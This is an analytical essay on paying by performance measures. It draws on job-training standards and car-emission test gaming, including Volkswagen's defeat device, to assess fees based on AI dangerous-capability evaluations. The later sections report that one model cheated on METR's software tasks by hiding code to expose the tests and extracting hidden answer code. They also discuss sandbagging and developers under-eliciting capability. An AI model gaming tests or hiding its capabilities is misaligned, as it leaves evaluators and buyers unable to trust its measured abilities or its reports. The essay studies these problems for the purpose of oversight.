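Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in a paper also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used the experiment to check the measures. An experiment can't show how much any one person benefited, so they sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and marital status, and analysed men and women separately. They estimated the effect of the training on each group's earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, then tested whether the groups with the best scores on the paid measures had also benefited most.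 They reconstructed those scores from survey answers and programme exit dates.

The performance measures were mostly not positively related to the benefits of training. Of the 32 relationships estimated, 20 were negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. Only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, and it was negative. Groups of women with higher wages at exit had gained less employment from the training. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in benefits between groups, and most explained far less. The measures did best among men, for whom employment 13 weeks after exit was positively related to all four estimates of benefit, though none of these relationships was significant at the 5% level.

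One explanation is that good training sometimes leads to more training. A person who goes on to a college course may have no wage when they leave the programme and much higher earnings five years later, so the measure counts one of the programme's better results as a failure.

Measuring outcomes 13 weeks after exit, instead of at exit, didn't solve the problem. Officials had introduced the later measures partly because they thought agencies were providing "quick fixes", such as help with finding any available job, instead of teaching skills. But in the experimental data, the 13-week measures were usually more weakly related to long-run benefits than wages at exit were.

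Much of the debate about JTPA concerned "cream skimming", the practice of enrolling people who would do well anyway. Heckman and colleagues review mixed evidence on how common it was. A study of Tennessee estimated that the programme's job-placement rate would have been 61.6% instead of 70.7% if eligible people had joined at random. This suggests that stronger candidates were more likely to enrol, though perhaps by their own choice rather than the programme's. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured the most disadvantaged applicants, despite the financial incentive not to. Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream skimming made little difference to the programme's total benefit, because they found few clear differences in how much various kinds of people gained.

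The larger problem was that the awards depended on something almost unrelated to the benefit of training. Smith reviews evidence mainly from JTPA and concludes that the standards did little to increase the programme's effect on employment and earnings but encouraged attempts to game them.

These results don't show that payment made the measures worse. Agencies were already competing for awards when the experiment took place, and the employment rate at exit may have been a poor guide to the benefit of training even before the awards began. Separating the two explanations requires data on how well the measure tracked that benefit before anyone was paid on it.

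### Comparing a measure before and after payment

In *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), Courty and Marschke estimate the correlation between a performance measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the measure starts to affect rewards. If the correlation falls, they infer that people are gaming the measure. The published version, *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, describes the test in terms of a change in the association between the measure and the goal when the measure is introduced.

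The test is useful because it does not require researchers to show directly that an agency has distorted its work. To show that, they would have to know what the agency would have done otherwise and how much good that would have achieved. Researchers have often studied timing tricks because these are unusually easy to recognise, but such tricks may not be the most harmful response to an incentive.

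To see why gaming would lower the correlation between agencies' scores and their true value, suppose that half the variance in scores comes from differences in true value and half from luck. The correlation is then the square root of one half, or about 0.71. When the buyer starts to pay for high scores, some agencies game heavily and others hardly at all. If this gaming is unrelated to true value and adds as much variance as true value and luck combined, true value accounts for only a quarter of the variance, and the correlation falls to 0.5.

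But a fall of that size could have an innocent cause. Perhaps the worst agencies improve in response to the award, so that the variance in true value shrinks to a third of its former size while the variance due to luck stays the same. True value again accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, and the correlation is again 0.5, without any gaming. In this example, a researcher could tell gaming from improvement by the spread of scores, which gaming widens and improvement narrows. Gaming can also leave the correlation unchanged at 0.71, as it would if every agency inflated its score by exactly five points. The buyer would then pay for improvement that had not happened.

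JTPA met some of the conditions for such a comparison. The department added the 13-week measures in 1988, after waiting for the data to become available, and the randomised experiment took place in the same period. Courty and Marschke applied their test to data from a public-sector organisation and found "evidence consistent with the existence of distortions". The cautious wording is appropriate because other things can change at the same time as a payment rule.

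A comparison group helps show whether a new payment rule caused the correlation to fall. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and Praag, 2015) applied the test to company performance measures based on profit after a charge for capital. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among those affected by a new rule with the change among those who aren't. If the correlation falls equally in both groups, the rule probably isn't the cause.

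The hardest requirement to meet is an independent estimate of true value, both before and after payment begins. Barnow notes in *The Role of Performance Management in Workforce Investment Programs* that routine performance systems usually lack the time and resources to follow a control group or track long-term results. The people being paid also must not be able to influence the estimate. If an agency could influence both the measure and the estimate, it could keep the two closely correlated while both became misleading.

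### Validity before and after payment

A measure that tracks true value when nobody is paid on it may stop doing so once money is involved. The earlier evidence comes from a time when people had less reason to look for ways to raise the number. For example, a training agency has little reason to manage a trainee's exit date until an award depends on whether the trainee has a job that day. The actions that raise the measure may always have differed widely from those that raise true value, without anyone having had a reason to exploit the difference.

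Heckman and colleagues don't rule out that a performance system could work, and they recommend long-term studies to find out which short-run measures predict lasting benefits. Courty and Marschke's result suggests that such studies also need to continue while the measure is in use. A buyer who wants to tie fees to a measure should therefore repeat any validation after payment starts, and keep the first payments small enough to afford a bad result.

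The JTPA evidence supports this advice, but a buyer can't use it to predict how quickly or how far another measure will deteriorate. The awards mostly went into agencies' budgets, not to owners or staff, and some caseworkers cared enough about needy applicants to ignore the incentive. A private company that could keep the money as profit might respond more strongly. Some evidence points to similar problems in other social programmes. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report that performance-based contracts have often raised measured performance while causing distortions, and that some governments have returned to fixed payments.

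The test would also be much harder for a buyer of frontier AI to run. In job training, earnings are easy to observe and thousands of people can take part in an experiment. The AI buyer can't wait for rare disasters, or ethically cause them, to find out whether a measure predicts them. For the worst harms, the buyer may never get the independent estimate of true value that the test requires.

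## Vehicle emission tests prepared by the manufacturer

Official measures of car emissions are easier to check against true values, because millions of cars burn fuel on public roads and that fuel can be measured. Carmakers want low scores on emission tests, much as an AI developer would want a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation and so might not try hard to elicit the capability. For decades, carmakers also prepared the test vehicles.

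A lot of money depended on the results. To sell a model in Europe, a carmaker needs type approval, which requires the car to meet pollution limits and receive an official figure for carbon dioxide (CO2). Many governments base car taxes and subsidies on that figure. In 2009 the EU adopted standards for the average official CO2 emissions of each maker's new cars. A maker that misses its target now owes €95 for each excess gram per kilometre, multiplied by the number of cars it registers. If it sells a million cars a year, each excess gram per kilometre costs it €95 million. Removing that gram saves the same amount whether the maker improves the engine or prepares the car better for the test.

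### The old European test

Until 2017 Europe tested vehicle emissions with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 km/h. Acceleration was gentle, the air conditioning stayed off and the room was between 20°C and 30°C.

The rollers had to imitate the resistance a car meets on the road. To measure this resistance, the manufacturer let a car coast on a test track and timed how quickly it slowed down. If the car coasted further, the rollers were set to a lower resistance and the car burned less fuel in the laboratory. The manufacturer therefore had good reason to choose a smooth track, fine weather, tyres that rolled easily and a version of the car without heavy extras. These choices could lower the measured fuel use without making the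 cars on sale any more efficient.

The rules gave manufacturers other ways to lower a car's official CO2 figure. They could start the test with a full battery, so that the engine used less fuel charging it. The rollers simulated the car's weight in steps, so removing a few kilograms could move a car into a lighter class. Manufacturers could also declare a CO2 figure lower than the laboratory's measurement, provided the measurement was no more than 4% above the declared figure.

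Engineers could also design cars for the test. A system that switches off the engine whenever the car stands still saves fuel on the road, but it saves more in a test where the car is stationary almost a quarter of the time. The official figure therefore overstates the benefit for most drivers.

All of this was lawful. Manufacturers paid the technical services that ran or witnessed the tests, and they could choose among the services and approval authorities of different EU countries.

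### A growing gap

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, has compared official figures with fuel use on the road for more than a decade. Its data for older cars come from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their mileage and fuel purchases. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the latest ICCT study, reports that emissions on the road exceeded the official figure by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016.

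The test procedure changed little in those years, so its unrealistic conditions can't explain the growth by themselves. Drivers may have contributed, such as by using air conditioning more, but the main cause is most likely that manufacturers got better at the test. A regulator who validated the procedure in 2001 would have found it close to accurate, but that finding would have been badly out of date by 2016. Comparing the years before and after the 2009 EU standards doesn't isolate their effect, because some countries already taxed cars by their official CO2 figures.

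Between 2009 and 2020, average official emissions under the old test fell by 26%, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 12%. More than half of the improvement that regulators recorded did not occur in actual driving.

Regulators used the laboratory test partly because it was precise. With the temperature, speeds and resistance fixed, two runs of the same car give nearly the same result, so officials can compare models. Results from real roads are far noisier because speed, load, weather and traffic vary between drivers, but averaging can reduce that noise. Suppose a car's official figure is 100 g/km and its true average on the road is 137. If laboratory runs vary by about 1%, averaging a hundred of them will give a very precise estimate of 100. If individual drivers' results vary by about 20%, the average of a hundred randomly chosen drivers will usually fall within 4% of 137. The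 road data would be much more useful to a regulator, even though any single driver's result could be badly wrong.

Repeatability also made the test easier to prepare for, because a maker knew every speed and condition in advance and could tune the car for those twenty minutes. Volkswagen used the same predictability to commit fraud.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, rather than CO2. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015.

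Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found that they differed from the test results. More standard laboratory testing would not have exposed this, because every repeat would have triggered the software again. The researchers didn't need to see the software or know why the results differed. US regulators then confronted Volkswagen, which at first denied using such a device but admitted it in September 2015, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. The case covered nearly 600,000 vehicles in the United States. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and estimates at the time put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion.

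Volkswagen pleaded guilty to Justice Department charges of conspiracy, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and using false statements to import cars.

Fraud of this kind can do great harm, but it probably explains much less of the average CO2 gap than lawful optimisation does. Volkswagen's software hid a different pollutant, and the CO2 gap appears across the industry. Even under the newer test, all 19 of the largest makes emit more on the road than their official figures, and Volkswagen's gap for cars other than plug-in hybrids is slightly below average. The strongest evidence comes from 2018, when cars approved under the old and new procedures were both on sale. The average gap for that year's cars was 30% against the old test's figures but only about 8% against the new test's. Changing a test's rules directly removes lawful allowances and unrealistic conditions, but would stop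 hidden cheating only by chance.

These figures don't show exactly how much each cause contributed to the gap. Some of it would exist even if manufacturers did nothing to prepare for the test, since a gentle drive in a warm room uses less fuel than a winter commute, and some cheating on CO2 may have gone undiscovered. Still, a buyer who checked only for fraud would have missed most of the problem.

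### A new test, and meters in the cars

The new procedure, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), began to replace the old one in 2017. Its drive is longer and faster, and the rules leave less room in how makers prepare a car. This brought the official figures much closer to the road, but the gap then started to widen again. Driver-reported data put it at about 12% for cars registered in 2023, up from 8% in 2018, and suggest that it stopped growing in 2024. (An earlier ICCT analysis, announced in *The gap between real-world and official values for CO2 emissions*, had it at 14% by 2022, so the level is less certain than the direction.)

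Since 2021 new cars in the EU have also had to carry meters that record their fuel use and distance driven. Garages and inspectors read the meters, some cars transmit the data wirelessly, and the European Environment Agency publishes the results. Díaz and colleagues analysed about 7.8 million cars and found these average gaps between official and road emissions:

| Year of registration | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Plug-in hybrids |
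|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports that the carmakers' association had objected that the ICCT's driver-reported data were not fully representative. The objection was reasonable, but the meters show a larger gap than the drivers reported. Díaz and colleagues think this is most likely because Spritmonitor mostly covers private cars, while company cars, which make up about 60% of new registrations in Europe, tend to have larger gaps.

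Even millions of meter readings can mislead if the cars they come from are not representative. According to CarExpert, the European Commission's first report covered 617,194 cars registered in 2021 and found a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels. Díaz and colleagues used several times as many cars from that year, gave more weight to models that sold more, and found a gap of about 18% for both. For 2023, the same weighting lowers the gap for cars other than plug-ins from about 23% to 19%. The newest cars in the data are more likely to be expensive models that send their readings to the manufacturer.

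The meters are not fully independent of the makers either. Makers install them, must demonstrate their accuracy when a model is approved, and collect much of the data. The ICCT warned in *Coming back to reality* (2022) that the readings are reliable only if the meters are accurate. If a maker's penalties come to depend on the meters, it will have a reason to want low readings, so someone else will need to check the meters.

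Official figures still understate emissions more for some makes than for others. Excluding plug-ins, the average gap over the three years was 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. A Toyota and a Renault with official figures of 100 g/km would therefore emit about 109 and 126 g/km on the road if each matched its make's average, but a tax based on the official figure would be the same for both. The difference between makes may partly reflect who buys the cars and how they drive.

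Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from all new cars fell by 28%, while their emissions on the road fell by about 15%. Fully electric cars account for nearly all of the real improvement. Without them, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%. The official figures were therefore a good guide to the effect of selling more electric cars, but a poor guide to the effect of other changes. An electric car emits no CO2 from its tailpipe in the laboratory or on the road, so selling more of them in place of petrol cars lowers both a maker's official average and its real tailpipe emissions.

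### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs down. Its official CO2 figure depends on the share of its distance that regulators assume the owner will drive mainly on the battery. They take this share, called the utility factor, from a curve that gives cars with a longer electric range a higher share.

Suppose a car emits nothing on the battery and 150 g/km on the engine. If the formula assumes that 80% of driving is electric, the official figure is 30 g/km. If owners do only 20% of their driving on the battery, the car emits 120 g/km, four times as much. This error would remain even if the laboratory measured emissions perfectly in both modes.

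Real cars resemble this example. Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*, which reports on an ICCT study of about 920,000 cars, puts the assumed share of distance driven on electricity at around 80% and the actual share at close to 20%. Between registration years 2021 and 2023, average official emissions fell from 37 to 29 g/km, while emissions on the road rose from about 130 to 134 g/km. Newer cars had a longer electric range, which lowered their official emissions, but their owners drove a smaller share of the distance on electricity. Bigger batteries therefore improved the score without, on average, reducing emissions on the road.

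The European Environment Agency (2026) published the latest official dataset on 3 September. It extends to cars registered in 2024. Transport & Environment (T&E), which campaigns for cleaner transport, analysed it in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Plug-ins registered in 2024 averaged 145 g/km on the road against an official 24. Conventional cars averaged 169 on the road, so the plug-ins emitted only 14% less. T&E opposes concessions for plug-ins, but its figure for 2023, 4.9 times the official value, is close to the ICCT's.

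Plug-ins make up only about a tenth of new car sales in the EU, but including them raises the average gap across all makes from 18% to 47%, and Volvo's from 16% to 163%. Díaz and colleagues also find that the gap for Mercedes plug-ins rose from 329% in 2021 to 614% in 2023. The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, says that plug-ins significantly help makers meet their fleet targets.

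### Measuring the gap without charging for it

The meters did not stop the gap from growing, which isn't surprising because no maker's target yet depends on the readings from its own cars. Under the law, the Commission is to assess a correction that could start in 2030. The ICCT favours a version that would lower a maker's target in proportion to any growth in its gap. For example, if a maker's gap rose from 18% to 24%, a target of 100 g/km would become about 95. The maker would then gain little by optimising for the test, although the original 18% gap would remain.

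National authorities must test cars in use to verify their official CO2 values, and this separate check already has financial consequences. If the authorities find deviations, or what the rules call "artificial strategies", the European Commission accounts for them when it calculates the manufacturer's average emissions.

For plug-ins, regulators planned to lower the assumed electric share in two steps, the first of which took effect in 2025. In a letter of March 2026, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), European carmakers and suppliers asked the Commission's president to freeze this share. The second step was due on 29 November 2026, but that weekend the Commission announced a delay until 2030, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*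 reports that the delay would cover cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, and that member states and the European Parliament can still object. In its draft, the Commission acknowledges a "significant difference" between official and road emissions, but justifies the delay as short-term flexibility that will let makers invest in cars with a longer electric range. In the ICCT's data, however, a longer range did not lead owners to drive more on electricity.

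## Dangerous-capability evaluations as a basis for fees

AI developers prepare their own models for dangerous-capability evaluations, much as carmakers prepared their own vehicles for emissions tests. Regulators knew they wanted low emissions, but it is less clear what dangerous-capability score a buyer should want. A model that can break into a computer network may still be well guarded against misuse.

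### How a test produces a score

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their method.

Testers can't let a model help someone make a real weapon, so they use stand-in tasks. In biology, the OpenAI team asked about the stages of an attack and about what had gone wrong in ordinary laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and simulated networks, in which it must carry out several steps in a row. Wallace and colleagues say that a high score on the cybersecurity tasks doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but that a low score is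 strong evidence that it lacks important skills.

The team then gave the model tools, including a terminal for running commands and a web browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions to the puzzles. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

Testers also have to decide how many tries to allow. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the model had 12 tries at each puzzle and passed if any try worked. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each puzzle on each try, and the tries are independent, it will score about 10% with one try and about 72% with 12.

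OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal is scored as a failure at the task, but an attacker may know how to get round it, so the team trained a version that almost never refused. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test, and it includes this training, the choice of tools and the number of attempts.

Another language model graded the written answers against a rubric. The team compared some of the scores with those of human experts, who scored about 20% on the questions on biological attacks and 54% on one of the laboratory tests. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and judged that the model fell short of High in both fields.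 No formula turned the scores into this verdict, so a fee formula would have to replace the group's judgement with a number.

### What extra effort adds

The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on the questions about biological attacks because it always refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the experts' 20%. A buyer who saw only the first result would have learned that the model refuses, but not how well it could answer the questions.

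In cybersecurity the extra work added little. gpt-oss never refused those tasks, and its browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Training on 264 puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. None of the several other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. The right number of attempts therefore depends on which attacker the buyer is worried about.

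Newer models benefit much more than older ones from a larger budget of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads or writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a testing company, gave models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra budget rarely changed results until recently because many models got stuck early. Since November 2025, frontier models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than normal. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

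These tests cost AISI about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. Staff time would add to this, but a developer with millions of dollars in fees at stake could afford the tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a change in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. A small budget runs out first on the longest tasks, the ones a buyer should worry about most. For instance, one of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

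The token budget also affects the apparent rate of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A buyer who kept testing at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate both how capable current models are and how quickly they are improving.

But a bigger budget doesn't always help. In AISI's tests, every model stopped improving within its usual budget on a set of medical questions. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds a similar split between two security benchmarks. Success on the offensive benchmark rose with spending, but the highest-scoring model on the defensive one spent less than some other models.

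A contract can't specify one budget that is adequate for every test, because the necessary amount depends on the task and the model. A limit that was high enough when the parties signed may be much too low a year later. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits details of elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

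### Three answers from the same test

The scoring rule can matter more than the budget. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests its final answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

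METR calculated the horizon under three rules for the cheating it had detected:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first rule, which counts cheating as failure, is METR's standard one. It makes sense for measuring whether the model can do the work as instructed, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. The third rule treats finding a bug in a test as proof that the model could do weeks of software engineering, which is hard to believe. Discarding the attempts, which seems like a fair compromise, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most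 informative.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's experts could use this other evidence to reach a judgement, but a fee calculated by formula would depend on the unreliable measurement. And if a fee had depended on METR's conclusion instead, OpenAI would have supplied some of the evidence for its own payment.

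If a contract cut the fee by $1 million for each hour of the horizon, switching between the first and third rules would change the fee by more than $258 million, which exceeds the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards.

If the fee fell with the measured horizon, the standard rule would also reward the developer for a model that cheats, because the horizon falls when a model cheats on a task it could have completed honestly. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the developer might not have to retrain the model to make it cheat more. Counting cheating as success would give the developer a reason to stop it, but the fee would then depend on a horizon that isn't credible.

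### Should the fee rise or fall with the score?

Even if the buyer solved these problems and obtained an accurate score, the score would measure what a model can do, while the buyer wants to pay for work that reduces harm.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately measures a model's hazardous knowledge, its tendency to refuse, and the harmfulness of the answers it gives. Knowledge alone can overstate the risk, because a model may know dangerous facts but refuse to share them. A high refusal rate can make a model look safer than it is, since the model may still give usable help with the few requests it accepts. None of these scores determines the others, and because they are in different units, adding them into a single number for a contract would be meaningless.

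A contract could base its fee on a model's score, the share of cyberattack tasks that the model can complete. In one version, the fee starts at $100 million and falls by $1 million for each percentage point. In another, it starts at zero and rises by $1 million for each point. Both versions require the developer to build extra safeguards if the score is 40% or higher.

| What the developer did | True pass rate | Reported score | Fee that falls | Fee that rises |
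|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed half of the capability | 30% | 30% | $70 million | $30 million |
| Tested a capable model badly and added no safeguards | 60% | 30% | $70 million | $30 million |
| Tested well and built the minimum safeguards | 60% | 60% | $40 million | $60 million |
| Tested well and built excellent safeguards | 60% | 60% | $40 million | $60 million |

Under the falling fee, a developer earns as much by testing badly as by removing the capability. This fee pays least to the two developers that tested properly, and it pays nothing extra for safeguards beyond the minimum. The rising fee rewards thorough testing, but it also pays the developer to make its model better at cyberattacks, for instance by training it on more attack puzzles.

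The theory of distortion can be used to calculate how much surplus is lost when a measure ignores safeguards. In the earlier example, a noiseless measure that responded to both safety work and gaming achieved 36% of the first-best surplus. Adding safeguards as another kind of safety work, equally valuable and equally costly but with no effect on the measure, reduces that share to 18%, even if gaming does no harm beyond its cost.

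A falling fee is easier to defend for a model like gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, so what it can do after retraining closely reflects the risk it poses. However, removing a capability may be difficult. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. A comparison of two different models is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer could make an honest effort to remove a capability and see little or no change in its fee.

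General progress in AI would also reduce the developer's fee. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI doesn't present this as a forecast, but if the trend continued through a two-year contract, the length would grow about 34-fold. A public project that hired a laboratory to build frontier AI, and paid it less as its models became more capable, would penalise the laboratory for doing the work it was hired to do.

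It can also be unclear whether a change in a measure of model behavior is good or bad. GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less misconduct, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

### The profit from a weak test

In the contract with the falling fee, suppose the true pass rate is 60%, a weak test gives 30%, and the extra safeguards would cost $10 million. An honest developer receives $40 million and spends $10 million on safeguards, leaving $30 million. A developer that uses the weak test receives $70 million and spends nothing on the extra safeguards. It keeps $40 million more than the honest developer, $30 million from the higher fee and $10 million from skipping the safeguards.

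Without the fee, the weak test would save the developer only the $10 million cost of safeguards, so the fee quadruples the reward for weak testing. The fee also makes the public less safe, because a model with a 60% pass rate goes into use without the safeguards the contract was supposed to require.

Noise is a much smaller problem than weak elicitation. On a test of 100 independent tasks, with one attempt at each, chance would typically move the score by about 5 points, while weak elicitation lowers it by 30.

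An evaluation's token limit could plausibly change a model's measured success rate by 25 percentage points. AISI illustrates why token limits matter for security decisions with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a contract's fee changed by $1 million per percentage point, the choice between those two limits would change the fee by $25 million.

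A developer has several ways to obtain the lower score:

- It can put less effort into elicitation, which saves money. A buyer can check the number of attempts and the token limit if the developer reports them, though AISI says that organisations don't do so consistently. It is much harder to check whether the engineers really tried to find the best instructions and tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's published framework 75% for justifying its elicitation methods, but noted that it lacked specifics such as how much computing power the developer would use for fine-tuning.
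- It can test an earlier version of the model, which costs almost nothing. There may be an innocent reason for this, since developers keep changing models until shortly before release. OpenAI used a near-final version of gpt-oss for its worst-case study and said so. A buyer could discover a switch by comparing the tested files with the ones in use, but only with access to both.
- It can narrow the set of tasks at little cost, perhaps by leaving out the longest ones. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A developer could use such tasks to assemble a test in which its latest model appeared to have become less dangerous. The buyer can prevent this by fixing the list in advance, but then the developer may learn what to prepare for.
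- It can train the model in a way that suppresses the behaviour only superficially, so that the capability remains. This costs more, may damage the model's legitimate work, and is probably the hardest to notice. It can also happen by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a failed attempt to remove a dangerous capability may leave a model that merely hides it.

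A developer that deliberately uses the last method is arranging for the model to sandbag. The others are forms of under-elicitation, in which people test too little or test the wrong thing. A model might also sandbag on its own initiative. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that a model with dangerous aims could benefit from staying below a cut-off score. Taylor and colleagues found that testers could not reliably identify models that hid their abilities.

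An honest developer would normally want to know if its model was sandbagging, but the falling fee weakens that motive. If its engineers suspect that a model is hiding 30 points of capability, confirming the suspicion will cost the company $30 million in fees. The company can therefore profit from not investigating, even if it did nothing to cause the sandbagging.

### Independent testers

Many of these options are available only because the developer runs the test. An outside tester whose pay didn't depend on the result would have no financial reason to set a low token limit or choose easy tasks. With full access, the tester could also remove the model's refusals and retrain the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If buyers could get such testers, under-elicitation would be a much smaller problem.

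Outside testers currently rarely have that kind of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers can send requests to a model and read its answers. Sometimes they can also see its reasoning or use a version with the refusals removed. Grey-box access lets them train the model on their own data and see some of its internal workings. White-box access gives them access to the whole system. Black-box access is the most common, and Charnock and colleagues warn that its results depend heavily on which elicitation techniques the tester uses.

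Testers also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build the right tools for the model or repeat failed runs. Much of a score's accuracy depends on these steps.

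METR had fairly good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final version, another version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR still couldn't produce a reliable horizon, because having access didn't resolve the question of how to score the model's cheating. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's review and approval of the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under similar terms.

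METR obtained more independence in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies shared their most capable internal models and a lot of private information, and had no right to approve the final report. However, any of them could have left the pilot without the public finding out, and they could remove private information from the report. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

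METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free tokens. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that relies on voluntary access still has a reason not to annoy the companies that grant it. Evaluators can also work more closely with companies. One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

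These companies cooperated when no contract fee was known to depend on the results. If each extra point a tester found cost the developer $1 million, the developer would benefit from a short test. It would also have legitimate reasons to ask for one, because outside testing takes up staff time, can delay a release and may expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries can control most of these risks, but a developer could still negotiate over each of them.

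A government buyer has more leverage than METR because it can refuse to pay. It could use the contract to guarantee access and time for testing, set audit terms, and forbid the developer from withdrawing quietly. The limits METR describes are therefore a better guide to voluntary testing than to what a determined buyer could achieve.

The buyer would still need capable testers. OpenAI's researchers used the company's own training system and its most effective internal techniques on gpt-oss, and assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. An outside team with full access to the model but a worse training system might miss capabilities that the developer could find. The best available tester may well be the company that the buyer is trying to check.

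### Paying for better elicitation

The buyer could instead pay the developer for testing thoroughly, whatever the score. This would be much better than basing the fee on the score, because the developer would have no reason to prefer a high or a low result.

The contract would also need a measure of thoroughness. The number of tokens or attempts would be easy to verify, but a developer paid by that number could use them where they made no difference. For example, OpenAI found that asking gpt-oss the same biology questions many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its score, but a developer paid by the attempt could still collect a fee for each repetition.

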